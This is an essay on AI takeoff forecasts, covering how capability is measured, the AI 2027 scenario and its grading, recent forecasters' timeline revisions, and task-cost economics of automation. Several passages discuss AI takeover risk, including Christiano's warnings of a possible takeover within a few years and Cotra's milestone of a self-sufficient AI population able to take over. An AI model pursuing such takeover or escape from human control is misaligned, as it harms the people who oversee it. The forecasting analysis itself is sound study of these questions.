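Cunningham and colleagues use the last measure in their calibration because it keeps the equations simple. It doesn't distort their estimate of the loop's strength, though it may look absurd. A scale that makes better algorithms seem to raise capability ten times as much also makes each unit of capability seem to help research a tenth as much, so the two effects cancel out. Algorithmic efficiency itself has a meaningful unit, since it measures savings in computing power.

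The condition for broad acceleration, by contrast, depends on the scale used to measure capability. If ECI scores rise steadily with the logarithm of efficiency, the same data give a superelasticity of zero when capability is defined as the exponential of the ECI score, but about −0.04 when it is defined as the score itself and the score is near 174. Cunningham and colleagues suggest defining broad capabilities by their economic value. This supplies a unit, but it means that changes in prices or regulation could change AI's measured ability.

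Time horizons have a familiar unit, but each added hour doesn't represent the same gain in ability either. Lee points out that Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. AI therefore gained as many hours in those two months as in its entire previous history, though on a logarithmic scale the gain was one more doubling.

The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its test suite for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, although the models had not changed. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

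Measuring progress by pretraining loss avoids having to choose tasks, but equal drops in loss don't correspond to equal gains in intelligence either. OpenAI notes that nobody knows the lowest possible loss, and that near that limit a smaller drop would correspond to a larger gain in intelligence.

Comparing how fast two companies covered the same range of capability doesn't require a scale with equal units. If one took 12 months to get from the level of GPT-5 to that of Fable 5.2 and another took 6, the second was twice as fast on any scale that ranks the models in the same order. But METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with its earlier progress at a lower level. The finding of a sharp change is fairly robust, but the factor of two depends on how the index spaces its points.

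### Could AI researchers fill the gaps?

The best reason to expect a broad acceleration is that general training has repeatedly produced skills nobody specifically trained for. OpenAI traces several of these skills to better prediction of text. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples, GPT-3.5 could hold a conversation, and GPT-4 could work productively through a chain of reasoning. More recent models have developed powerful abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities when the loss on its code falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

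If AI researchers improve pretraining, the gains could reach many fields at once. OpenAI thinks many such improvements in quick succession are conceivable as soon as 2027, because researchers in this area have often missed simple ideas for years.

Skills have also carried over to physical tasks. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) describes a robotics test in which Opus 4.7, a general model, completed all the tasks but one in under 10 minutes. People working with an AI model had needed 181 minutes for the whole set. They had also had trouble with the task Opus failed, which involved moving a ball back to where it started.

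Predictions that AI won't acquire particular skills have often been wrong. Second Thoughts used the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 as an example of something models could hardly do, and GPT-6 Astra has since solved almost all of the interactive puzzles in the later ARC-AGI-3. One Useful Thing reports faster-than-exponential improvement on GDPval, a test in which professionals from many fields compare AI's work with that of human experts.

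This is good evidence that the line between narrow and broad capabilities moves, but weaker evidence that it will disappear, because the latest and largest gains have again been in fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity, where success is easy to recognise. The gains on GDPval are the more important exception, though its tasks still come with instructions.

Superhuman AI researchers could work directly on the skills AI still lacked, rather than waiting for skills to carry over by luck. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a narrow system that, while trying to raise benchmark scores, discovers how to learn from very few examples and keep learning while people use it. An AI like that could pick up a profession on the job, as a new employee does, and progress in one field would quickly spread to others.

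A more ordinary way to fill the gaps is to build practice environments for the skills AI lacks, but current agents are still poor at this. According to iXBT, they succeeded at only 29% of OpenAI's tasks that involved building environments to train and evaluate models. That rate could rise quickly, but some skills also depend on slow feedback from the world. Even an AI that learned from one example instead of a thousand would have to wait five years to find out whether a five-year plan had worked, unless it could learn enough from old plans or a good simulation.

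## How have takeoff forecasts fared, and what do forecasters expect now?

Since early 2025, most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve. In November 2026, several of the best-known forecasters moved their dates for fully automated AI research earlier, to 2027, mainly because METR had found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. A year earlier, some of them had been moving their dates later.

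### What AI 2027 predicted

The takeoff forecast that attracted the most attention is a story. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, describe how an imaginary company called OpenBrain automates its own research and sets off an intelligence explosion. Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI the year before and founded the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario. Its main steps are:

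| Date in the scenario | Milestone | Speed of algorithmic progress compared with no AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | AI assistants help with coding | 1.5 times |
| March 2027 | Superhuman coder | 4 times |
| September 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50 times |
| Around the end of 2027 | Superintelligence, if the race continues | |

The title of *AI 2027* makes the year look like a firmer prediction than it was. In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later. For example, a forecaster could give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think AGI will probably arrive after 2028. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 by the time the scenario came out. His co-author Eli Lifland expected a superhuman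 coder in 2030, although the group's model gave December 2028.

### How the scenario compares with events

The AI Futures Project has graded the AI 2027 scenario several times. In February 2026, its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. A milestone that the scenario places 20 months after publication would arrive after about 31 months at 65% of the predicted pace, or about 27 months at 75%.

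The forecasters assigned these grades themselves, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that the grades depend on which measures it includes and how it combines them. Some individual predictions are easier to check. In the scenario, China's best models were about six months behind OpenBrain's, and the real gap in August was about seven months on the ECI. The scenario also had China merging its AI projects into one by mid-2026, but that had not happened, and AI companies' security was worse than predicted. The largest numerical error was in the forecast of how prominent AI would become in public opinion.

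Kokotajlo's earlier forecasts have a similar record. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay Kokotajlo published in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that text predictors would turn into chatbots and then into agents that write notes to themselves, and he was about right on the size of the largest training run in 2024. His political, geopolitical and cultural predictions mostly failed. Nardo expects politics to matter more from now on, which would make even good technical forecasters less reliable.

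In November 2026, the AI Futures Project judged that actual progress had overtaken the scenario. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, based on METR's study, that AI now makes overall progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which they put five months ahead of AI 2027. This comparison uses a single measure, whereas the August grade combined many. The size of the lead also depends on how one converts the scenario's figures, which cover only algorithms, into overall progress. If algorithms used to provide half of all progress, they would have to advance about 2.4 times as fast to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast. The scenario passes 2.4 before March 2027, so by this conversion the lead would be less than four months.

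### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) estimates when AI will automate coding, then when it will match people's research taste, and finally how fast progress will go after that. It puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did, largely because it assumes that AI will speed up research less before coding is fully automated. Lifland's median date for AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive work was 2031 in April 2025 and 2035 by November.

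Between January and April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an *Automated Coder* moved earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An Automated Coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. The forecast moved partly because the group had switched to METR's revised time horizons, which showed a shorter doubling time for the same models.

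Time horizons have a serious weakness as a forecasting tool, because nobody knows what length of task corresponds to an Automated Coder. In August the group therefore added two other methods. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. The other, which the group prefers, extrapolates *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. A simple version assumes that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, since an uplift of 1 means no help at all. If today's uplift is $U_0$, the uplift at full automation is $U_{AC}$ and the doubling time is $T$, the wait is

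$$t = T \log_2 \frac{U_{AC}-1}{U_0-1}$$

Kokotajlo's central guesses were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at full automation. That requires a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, so an Automated Coder would arrive around May 2028. The starting value makes a large difference:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Basis | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
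| 1.04 | Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, from a METR study | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's central guess | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey, taken at face value | September 2027 |

The three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found somewhat reassuring. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they concede that they may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their views. Brendan Halstead, another member of the group, thought the model was too confident and lowered its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%, partly to allow for mistakes nobody had thought of. The August version added the time needed to train each new model, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

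### Why the dates jumped in November

METR guessed that AI causes perhaps 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would make progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave this less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of a *Superhuman AI Researcher* before 2029. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the best people in the world without AI. Now every forecaster in the group thinks it will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Lifland and colleagues checked the first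 date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of their productivity exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's benefit to research per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
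| Run the AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

The last method depends heavily on METR's estimate. It discards every simulated future in which AI speeds up progress too little. In those that remain, automation happens unusually fast, so they predict an early date. If METR's estimate is too high, the method has kept the wrong simulations. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the dates moved later. They looked for reasons why METR's estimate was so far from the model's predictions but did not reach firm conclusions.

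At the low end of METR's range, Anthropic's progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before, and the same 80% share would make the speed-up from AI 1.24 times. METR also warns that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted has more than one plausible interpretation. The study gives forecasters good reason to move their dates earlier, but only weak support for choosing a particular month.

### Who was too slow?

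The 1.24 would fall within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Ryan Greenblatt had expected for 2026. On METR's central estimate, he was too low, and so was Todd. In the spring, Todd reasoned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made Anthropic's researchers perhaps 1.6 times as productive, which would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast because research also needs computing power. He thought the jump in scores with Claude Mythos Preview was more likely to be a fluke or the result of an unusually large training run. One of his tests for a real acceleration was whether the next one or two big releases also beat the ECI trend, which Fable 5.2 did in November.

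Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, reached a similar view in July. He pointed out in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that Anthropic's progress had apparently returned to its old rate in the two months after Mythos Preview, even though staff were using the model heavily. He added that two data points could not settle the matter and that another fast release would be a big deal. The unreleased models that METR later examined counted against his reading.

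Opinion has also swung with recent product releases. Wiblin recalls that in October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" that would need another decade of work. Two months later, after trying newer agents, Karpathy wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

In October 2026, Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* compared forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. When they predicted an event in six months, expecting it in six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

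An older tournament produced the same ranking of superforecasters and experts. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median superforecaster predicted 2035 and the median AI expert predicted 2030, but AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

This record is a good reason not to dismiss a forecast just because it sounds extreme. It is less useful for deciding whose forecasts to trust next, since anyone who always expects fast progress will look good after a fast period. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had expected superhuman coders later than Kokotajlo's group did because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. During 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts later, towards FutureSearch's, and someone comparing the forecasts at the end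 of that year might have judged FutureSearch's more accurate. In early 2026 the two men moved their forecasts earlier again, and FutureSearch now describes many of the scenario's details as scarily close to reality.

### What others expect now

In August and September 2025, before most of these swings, Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They broadly agreed that AI would go from assisting developers to working autonomously, but disagreed about when this would happen and what would follow. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the companies. The interviews show which arguments researchers find convincing, but 25 are too few to reliably estimate what the whole field believes.

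A year later, on September 28, 2026, *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) described a white paper whose authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, a co-founder of Anthropic and Geoffrey Hinton. In one of their scenarios, a year's worth of advances happens within weeks. They estimate that once AI reaches expert level in research, a developer could run the equivalent of millions of top human researchers. They don't give a date, and they say an intelligence explosion is far from certain because limited computing power, slow training runs or diminishing returns could prevent it. They want governments to have ways to pause or slow the work before an intelligence explosion begins.

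Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic study, drew a stronger conclusion from it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from a doubling of overall progress and works out how much faster the researchers must be:

1. Part of the progress comes from larger training runs, so algorithms must be improving about 2 to 3 times as fast as before.
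2. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and computing power matter equally, labour has to grow by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the figure to perhaps 10.

This is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The argument makes the staff's estimate more believable, but it assumes METR's doubling, so it can't confirm it. The extrapolation also depends on the feedback continuing to strengthen, which METR has not observed.

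Paul Christiano, who had argued for a slow takeoff, now expects very rapid progress soon. In November, he said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano also said in a podcast that a takeover might be possible within 6 to 12 months, and that he called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. Both statements are consistent with his old definition of a slow takeoff, which concerned how fast world output doubles, not whether people stay in control.

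Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the November changes but thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, even without a slowdown. He adds that small changes in an exponential rate can shift the date a lot.

Other forecasters reject the whole approach. In November 2025, Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, called the scenario "a work of fiction, not a work of science" and said AGI would not arrive in 2027. It is too early to judge that prediction, but his evidence was that Kokotajlo had moved his dates later, and Kokotajlo has since moved them earlier again. Naam has a better objection. He thinks AI 2027, like METR's chart, greatly overestimates what AI can do in real research. If he is right,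 the extrapolations in the November table that rely on benchmark scores will prove too early. METR's study doesn't refute him, because its public evidence also comes from a benchmark index.

### How the wording changes the date

Some of these forecasters disagree less than their dates suggest, because they are forecasting different things:

| Target | What it requires | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A company would rather lose its human software engineers than AI coding | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median, April 2026) |
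| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones | Probably 2027 (AI Futures Project, November 2026) |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 (the same group and month) |
| All tasks | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 (survey median, 2023) |
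| All occupations | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 (survey median, 2023) |

The AI Futures Project labels the third of these "AGI" in its charts. It requires only mental work, so its date should be earlier than those for the two survey questions, which also include physical work.

The difference between the survey medians is harder to justify. AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers both questions, which were about what machines could do, not when employers would adopt them. Since occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation at about the same time. A gap this large suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast and reacted to the wording. The answers also predate reasoning models, so they are a poor guide to what researchers expect in late 2026.

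The conditions a forecast assumes matter as much as the milestone it predicts. Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Some of its members had already been assuming this, although its documentation implied that they were allowing for slowdowns. If companies agree to the limits that Amodei proposed and no Superhuman AI Researcher appears in 2027, the forecast will not have been wrong, but nobody will be able to show that it was right.

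### Do forecasters have something to gain?

Marcus described AI 2027 as practically marketing material for OpenAI and Anthropic, which can raise more money if investors think AGI is close. Company leaders do have an incentive to predict that AGI is close, though by Todd's scoring their forecasts were only slightly too early. That motive fits Kokotajlo less well. Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı* reports that he risked about $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign an agreement that would have kept him from criticising the company. OpenAI later let him keep the shares, so he may still profit if the company succeeds.

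Kokotajlo also advocates slowing AI development. His group's plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, would use international rules to delay superintelligence until about 2040, and Lifland and colleagues used their November forecast to argue for a pause. Early forecasts make that case more urgent, but in 2025 they had moved their forecasts to later dates, even though this weakened their case and Marcus used the change in a headline.

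## Why might the range of affordable tasks matter more than AGI status?

A law firm that knew exactly when AGI would arrive still wouldn't know which work to hand to AI, or whether doing so would save money. That depends on how often the AI succeeds at each task, the cost of checking its results, and how much damage the remaining mistakes do. Critics of the AGI label therefore think the range of tasks AI can do at acceptable cost is a better guide to its effects on work. They are right about most decisions employers face. But if a system could quickly learn any new task, displaced workers could no longer escape automation by moving to new kinds of work, as they have in the past. AI research also consists of tasks, so a takeoff could begin without anyone settling what counts as AGI.

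### The argument step by step

1. Employers pay for the performance of tasks.
2. An employer has reason to give a task to AI when the full cost is no higher than the cost of having a person do it.
3. The full cost depends on the price of the AI, its success rate on that task, the cost of checking, the damage from errors and the way the firm organises its work.
4. None of these changes on the day a system earns the label "AGI".
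5. Employers therefore have no reason to act differently on that day, and the range of tasks AI can do at acceptable cost is a better guide to what they will do.

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best-known defence of the claim that the AGI label changes nothing. In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI Snake Oil in May 2025, they contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Nobody could doubt that the Manhattan Project had reached its goal, because a bomb explodes, and the bomb had immediate effects on the war. They expect people to disagree about whether a system counts as AGI, and they expect its economic effects to come only after companies develop useful products, workers are trained, firms reorganise and governments pass new laws.

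They think the definition in OpenAI's charter, outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, could be very useful to people who care about AI's effects. But they consider it a category error to test whether a system outperforms people at their jobs by studying it on its own in a laboratory. Whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients. A laboratory can't test for that, because it is a fact about the world and not about the system.

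This doesn't mean that Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have small effects. *AI as Normal Technology*, their longer essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute setting out their general view, counts even electricity as a "normal" technology. Narayanan explained the comparison in a July conference talk, published by AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on* (2026). Factory owners first tried replacing their steam engines with electric generators, which didn't work. The large gains came when they rearranged whole factories around the assembly line, which took 40 years to develop.

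Narayanan and Kapoor claim that nothing sudden will happen on the day a system becomes AGI, and the argument above supports this well. Their separate claim that the effects will take decades rests mostly on evidence from past technologies. AI could become affordable for hundreds of tasks within three years without crossing any special threshold, so someone can accept the argument about tasks and still expect very fast change.

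### A job as a bundle of tasks

Economists were analysing work by task long before language models. In 2003, David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane studied how computers had changed American jobs by dividing occupations into tasks and separating the *routine* ones, which follow rules a programmer can write down, from the rest. Computers replaced people in routine tasks such as bookkeeping calculations, and made people more productive at solving unfamiliar problems and dealing with other people. Industries that adopted computers faster also shifted faster towards non-routine work.

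Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo later built a model in which each task goes to the cheaper performer. Let $W$ be a person's hourly wage and $R$ the hourly price of a machine. In an hour, a person completes $\gamma_i$ units of task $i$ and the machine completes $\eta_i$ units. The machine gets the task if

$$\frac{R}{\eta_i} \le \frac{W}{\gamma_i}$$

Suppose a legal assistant earns $40 an hour and drafts two standard letters an hour, so each letter costs $20. A machine that costs $10 an hour and drafts five letters an hour produces them for $2 each. But the machine needs ten hours to resolve a client's complaint that takes the assistant one hour, which would cost $100 instead of $40, so the assistant keeps handling complaints. If the machine's price then falls to $3 an hour, a complaint costs $30, and it becomes cheaper to use the machine for complaints too. The machine is no more capable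 than before, so no test of AGI would detect the change.

The changes that matter most in this model are automation, which moves existing tasks from people to machines, and the invention of new tasks in which people have an advantage. A job survives as long as it contains enough tasks that people do more cheaply than machines, though its content may change a great deal.

The model works less well if employers want more than a list of finished tasks. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) divides software work into three layers: deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something the team can answer for. Studies have found that developers spend between 9% and 61% of their time writing code, so an AI that wrote all of it would still leave much of the job undone. Test scores can mislead for the same reason. AI can pass the bar exam, but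 Narayanan points out that a lawyer's daily work is different from answering exam questions.

Adding "being accountable" to the list of tasks could fix the model, but whether AI can do that task depends partly on law and custom. A court may require a person to sign a document even if an AI wrote all of it. This weakens the claim that employers simply buy tasks. It doesn't strengthen the case for the AGI label, though, because a test of mental abilities can't show whom a court would hold responsible.

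### What does a task cost with AI?

A firm that uses AI also has to pay for checking, for redoing failed work and for mistakes that slip through. If a person redoes every failure that the check catches, the expected cost of a task is

$$\text{cost with AI} = a + v + (1-p)H + qL$$

- $a$ is the price of one AI attempt.
- $v$ is the cost of checking it.
- $p$ is the chance that the attempt succeeds.
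- $H$ is the cost of having a person do the task.
- $q$ is the chance of an error that nobody notices in time.
- $L$ is the loss from such an error.

Consider a task that costs $100 in human time ($H$). An AI attempt costs $5 ($a$) and checking it costs $17 ($v$), so the firm spends $22 before it knows whether the work is usable. If the AI's success rate ($p$) is 60%, a person has to redo 40% of the tasks, which adds an average of $40 per task. The average total is then $62, compared with $100 for human work alone. If checking catches every error, the AI route breaks even when $p = (a+v)/H$, which here is 22%.

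Now add a 5% chance of an undetected error that costs $1,000. This adds $50 to the average cost, and the AI route becomes more expensive than the person:

| Success rate | Chance of an undetected $1,000 error | Expected cost with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 0 | $100 |
| 60% | 0 | $62 |
| 60% | 1% | $72 |
| 60% | 5% | $112 |
| 90% | 5% | $82 |

In the $112 case, halving the price of the AI would save $2.50 per task, while halving the rate of undetected errors would save $25. This firm would therefore benefit far more from more dependable models than from cheaper ones.

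A fair comparison also has to include human mistakes. If people make the same $1,000 error on 3% of tasks, a task done by a person costs an average of $130. People redo 40% of the tasks in the AI route, so its cost rises too, but only from $112 to $124. AI is then cheaper, even though it leads to about twice as many errors.

When mistakes are cheap, a firm may skip checking altogether. If a bad result costs $20, using the AI unchecked costs $5 plus 40% of $20, or $13. At $1,000 per bad result, it would cost $405. This fits AI Snake Oil's observation that the agents of early 2025 could handle tasks where errors mattered little, but not ones where they had to act independently in the real world. Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker* (2026) quotes an essay arguing that a tool must be nearly flawless to automate work, so AI will often be more useful as a collaborator. The table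 shows that this standard is too strict when checking is cheap, since a 60% success rate can be good enough. It is about right when nobody can check the result and a mistake is expensive.

The pattern of failures matters as well as their number. Narayanan notes in his talk that an agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed on the same 70% of tasks, or might fail unpredictably on any of them, and that the agent benchmarks his team examined treat these as the same. He considers the unpredictable agent pretty useless for deployment. With the costs above and a 60% success rate, that depends on the check:

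- If the firm knows which tasks the AI can do, it sends only those to the AI and doesn't check them. The average cost is $43.
- If failures are random but the check is dependable, the firm can let the AI try again until it succeeds. The average cost is about $37.
- If failures are random and the firm can't check, the average cost is $405.

Random failure is therefore the least harmful kind when work is easy to check, as in much of programming, but it is disastrous when checking is impossible and mistakes have serious consequences.

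Firms also face one-off costs, such as connecting the AI to their records and retraining staff. If this costs $20,000 and the firm then saves $38 a task, as in the $62 case, it recovers the money after about 526 tasks. That takes about two weeks for a company that does 1,000 of them a month, but more than four years for one that does ten. Only the larger company would have good reason to buy the model, even though it is available to both.

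None of these calculations includes AGI status. The label could still be useful indirectly, because a system with the full breadth of human abilities would probably succeed often at many tasks. How useful it is depends on how strict the definition is. A system can meet a loose definition while failing at most of a firm's work, but if the definition requires full marks in all ten of Hendrycks and colleagues' domains, firms would probably have been using AI profitably for years before any system qualified.

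### Services and specialists

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed replacing the picture of one general mind with *comprehensive AI services* (CAIS). A service is a task that a system performs for a client, such as translating a document or designing an aircraft part. One of the services would be developing new services. An AI industry with that ability could eventually provide any service, so it would have general intelligence even if no single system did. In a 2018 EA Global talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler said that the C in CAIS "does the work of the G in AGI".

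Drexler separates the range of affordable tasks from AGI status because he thinks people confuse learning with competence. We call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well. In humans these abilities usually go together, but a developer can use one program to train an AI system and then release a product that no longer learns. A company that wants translations doesn't need a system that could also learn to design aircraft.

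His prediction about products has held up less well. He thought that services as different as translation, theorem proving and computer hacking would, or easily could, run on largely separate systems, but companies now sell single models that do all three. This doesn't undermine his argument about demand, since most customers of a general model still pay for it to do particular tasks.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, defend specialised systems more directly in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that a system with limited resources does better by concentrating on a few tasks than by attempting many, and that training a model on competing tasks can make it worse at each. In their words, the AI that "folds our proteins should not be the AI that folds our laundry". AlphaFold, which predicts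 the shapes of proteins, achieved its results by concentrating on that one problem.

Goldfeder and colleagues also deny that humans are general. They argue that Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant at chess only because other people are bad at it, and that an ordinary computer can beat him. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, since a brain could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

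That reply is correct but has little bearing on the economy. Part of Goldfeder and colleagues' case rests on the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no learning method beats the others when averaged over every possible problem. Most possible problems have no pattern, and nobody pays to have them solved. Paid tasks share many skills, such as reading instructions and reasoning about causes, so training on one can help with another. The researchers accept that shared structure can help, and general models have made many of the biggest advances of 2026.

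Cost is a better argument for specialised systems. If one costs $2 million to build and saves $1 per task compared with a general model, it pays for itself after two million tasks. Specialised systems should therefore outcompete general models when many customers need the same task done repeatedly, but not when the work is varied or rare.

### What if AI can learn the new tasks too?

When machines took over a task in the past, people could move to tasks the machines couldn't do. Power looms, for example, could only weave. AI Snake Oil relies on this pattern when it calls humans "a moving target" who will shift to whatever work AI has not yet automated. A system general enough to pick up new tasks as they appear would break the pattern, and this is the best reason to think generality matters for workers.

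The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, considers it almost a tautology that no jobs will be left if AI can do everything a human can, but better. theahura writes that a company could get AI there by paying people to record themselves doing whatever it wants to automate, then training its next model on the recordings. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in *Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI*, suggests a faster route, in which copies of one model would work in every kind of job, learn as they went and combine what they had learned, which human workers can't do.

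The claim about jobs is less of a tautology than it looks, because AI could be better at a job without being cheaper. In the earlier example, the AI could settle a client's complaint, but at $10 an hour it cost more than the assistant. Some customers will also pay extra for a human teacher or priest. If AI could do everything at a lower full cost, and customers didn't mind the lack of a human, the conclusion would nearly follow. But people disagree about whether AI will reach that point.

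How long a new task remains human work matters more than whether a system counts as AGI. Suppose new tasks amounting to 2% of all work appear each year, and people do each one until AI can do it more cheaply. If that takes 20 years, these tasks provide people with about 40% of all work at any time. If it takes two years, they provide 4%, and if it takes six months, only 1%. This share shrinks steadily as AI adapts faster, with no sudden drop when a system qualifies as AGI. The measure of progress that Goldfeder and colleagues prefer, how fast a system learns new tasks, is therefore more useful to a worker than most definitions of AGI.

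The delay could become short even if AI doesn't learn on the job. AI Snake Oil noted in 2025 that systems built like OpenAI's o3 could acquire a lasting skill only when developers updated them. But if a company releases a new model every few months and has good recordings of a task, the delay could still be much shorter than a career.

In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Tawil reduces the debate about jobs to two questions: when AI will complete many work tasks reliably, and how strong the forces that create new jobs are. Someone could answer both without mentioning AGI, but generality still affects both answers because an AI that learns quickly could take over the new jobs as well as the old ones.

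### Which milestones would be more useful?

Rejecting AGI as a milestone doesn't mean that no threshold matters. Several researchers have proposed others, each for a different purpose:

| Milestone | What it requires | What it is useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI (Karnofsky) | A transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution | Judging the size of AI's effects |
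| AI automates more than half of AI research (Sarma and colleagues) | Substantial automation of most research at AI companies | Knowing when to revise plans that assume slow progress |
| A self-sufficient AI population (Cotra) | AI could keep running and copying itself if every human died | Judging whether AI could take over the world |

The oldest of these is from Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He wanted a term that didn't depend on how closely AI resembles a human mind. A system could count as transformative if it greatly sped up one important science, even if it was poor at most other things. Since people might disagree about what is comparable to the Industrial Revolution, he also gave more specific tests. One is whether AI can do the tasks that earned more than half of the world's wages in 2016, without help and for about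 what it would cost to employ people.

That test already includes cost, and its fixed date avoids the problem Togelius raised, that the list of valuable tasks keeps changing. But it covers only what AI *could* do at that cost, and employers might still be slow to use it. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend separate forecasts for technical capability, deployment, and the transformation of society.

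Ajeya Cotra proposed a self-sufficient AI population as a milestone early in 2026 in Planned Obsolescence, because she thinks people can too easily water down the term "AGI". Such a population would have to run robots that maintain power stations, mine quartz, make chips and build data centres without people. She thinks one might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. She writes that many people who say AGI is already here would find this forecast crazy, which shows that her milestone reveals disagreements hidden by the term "AGI".

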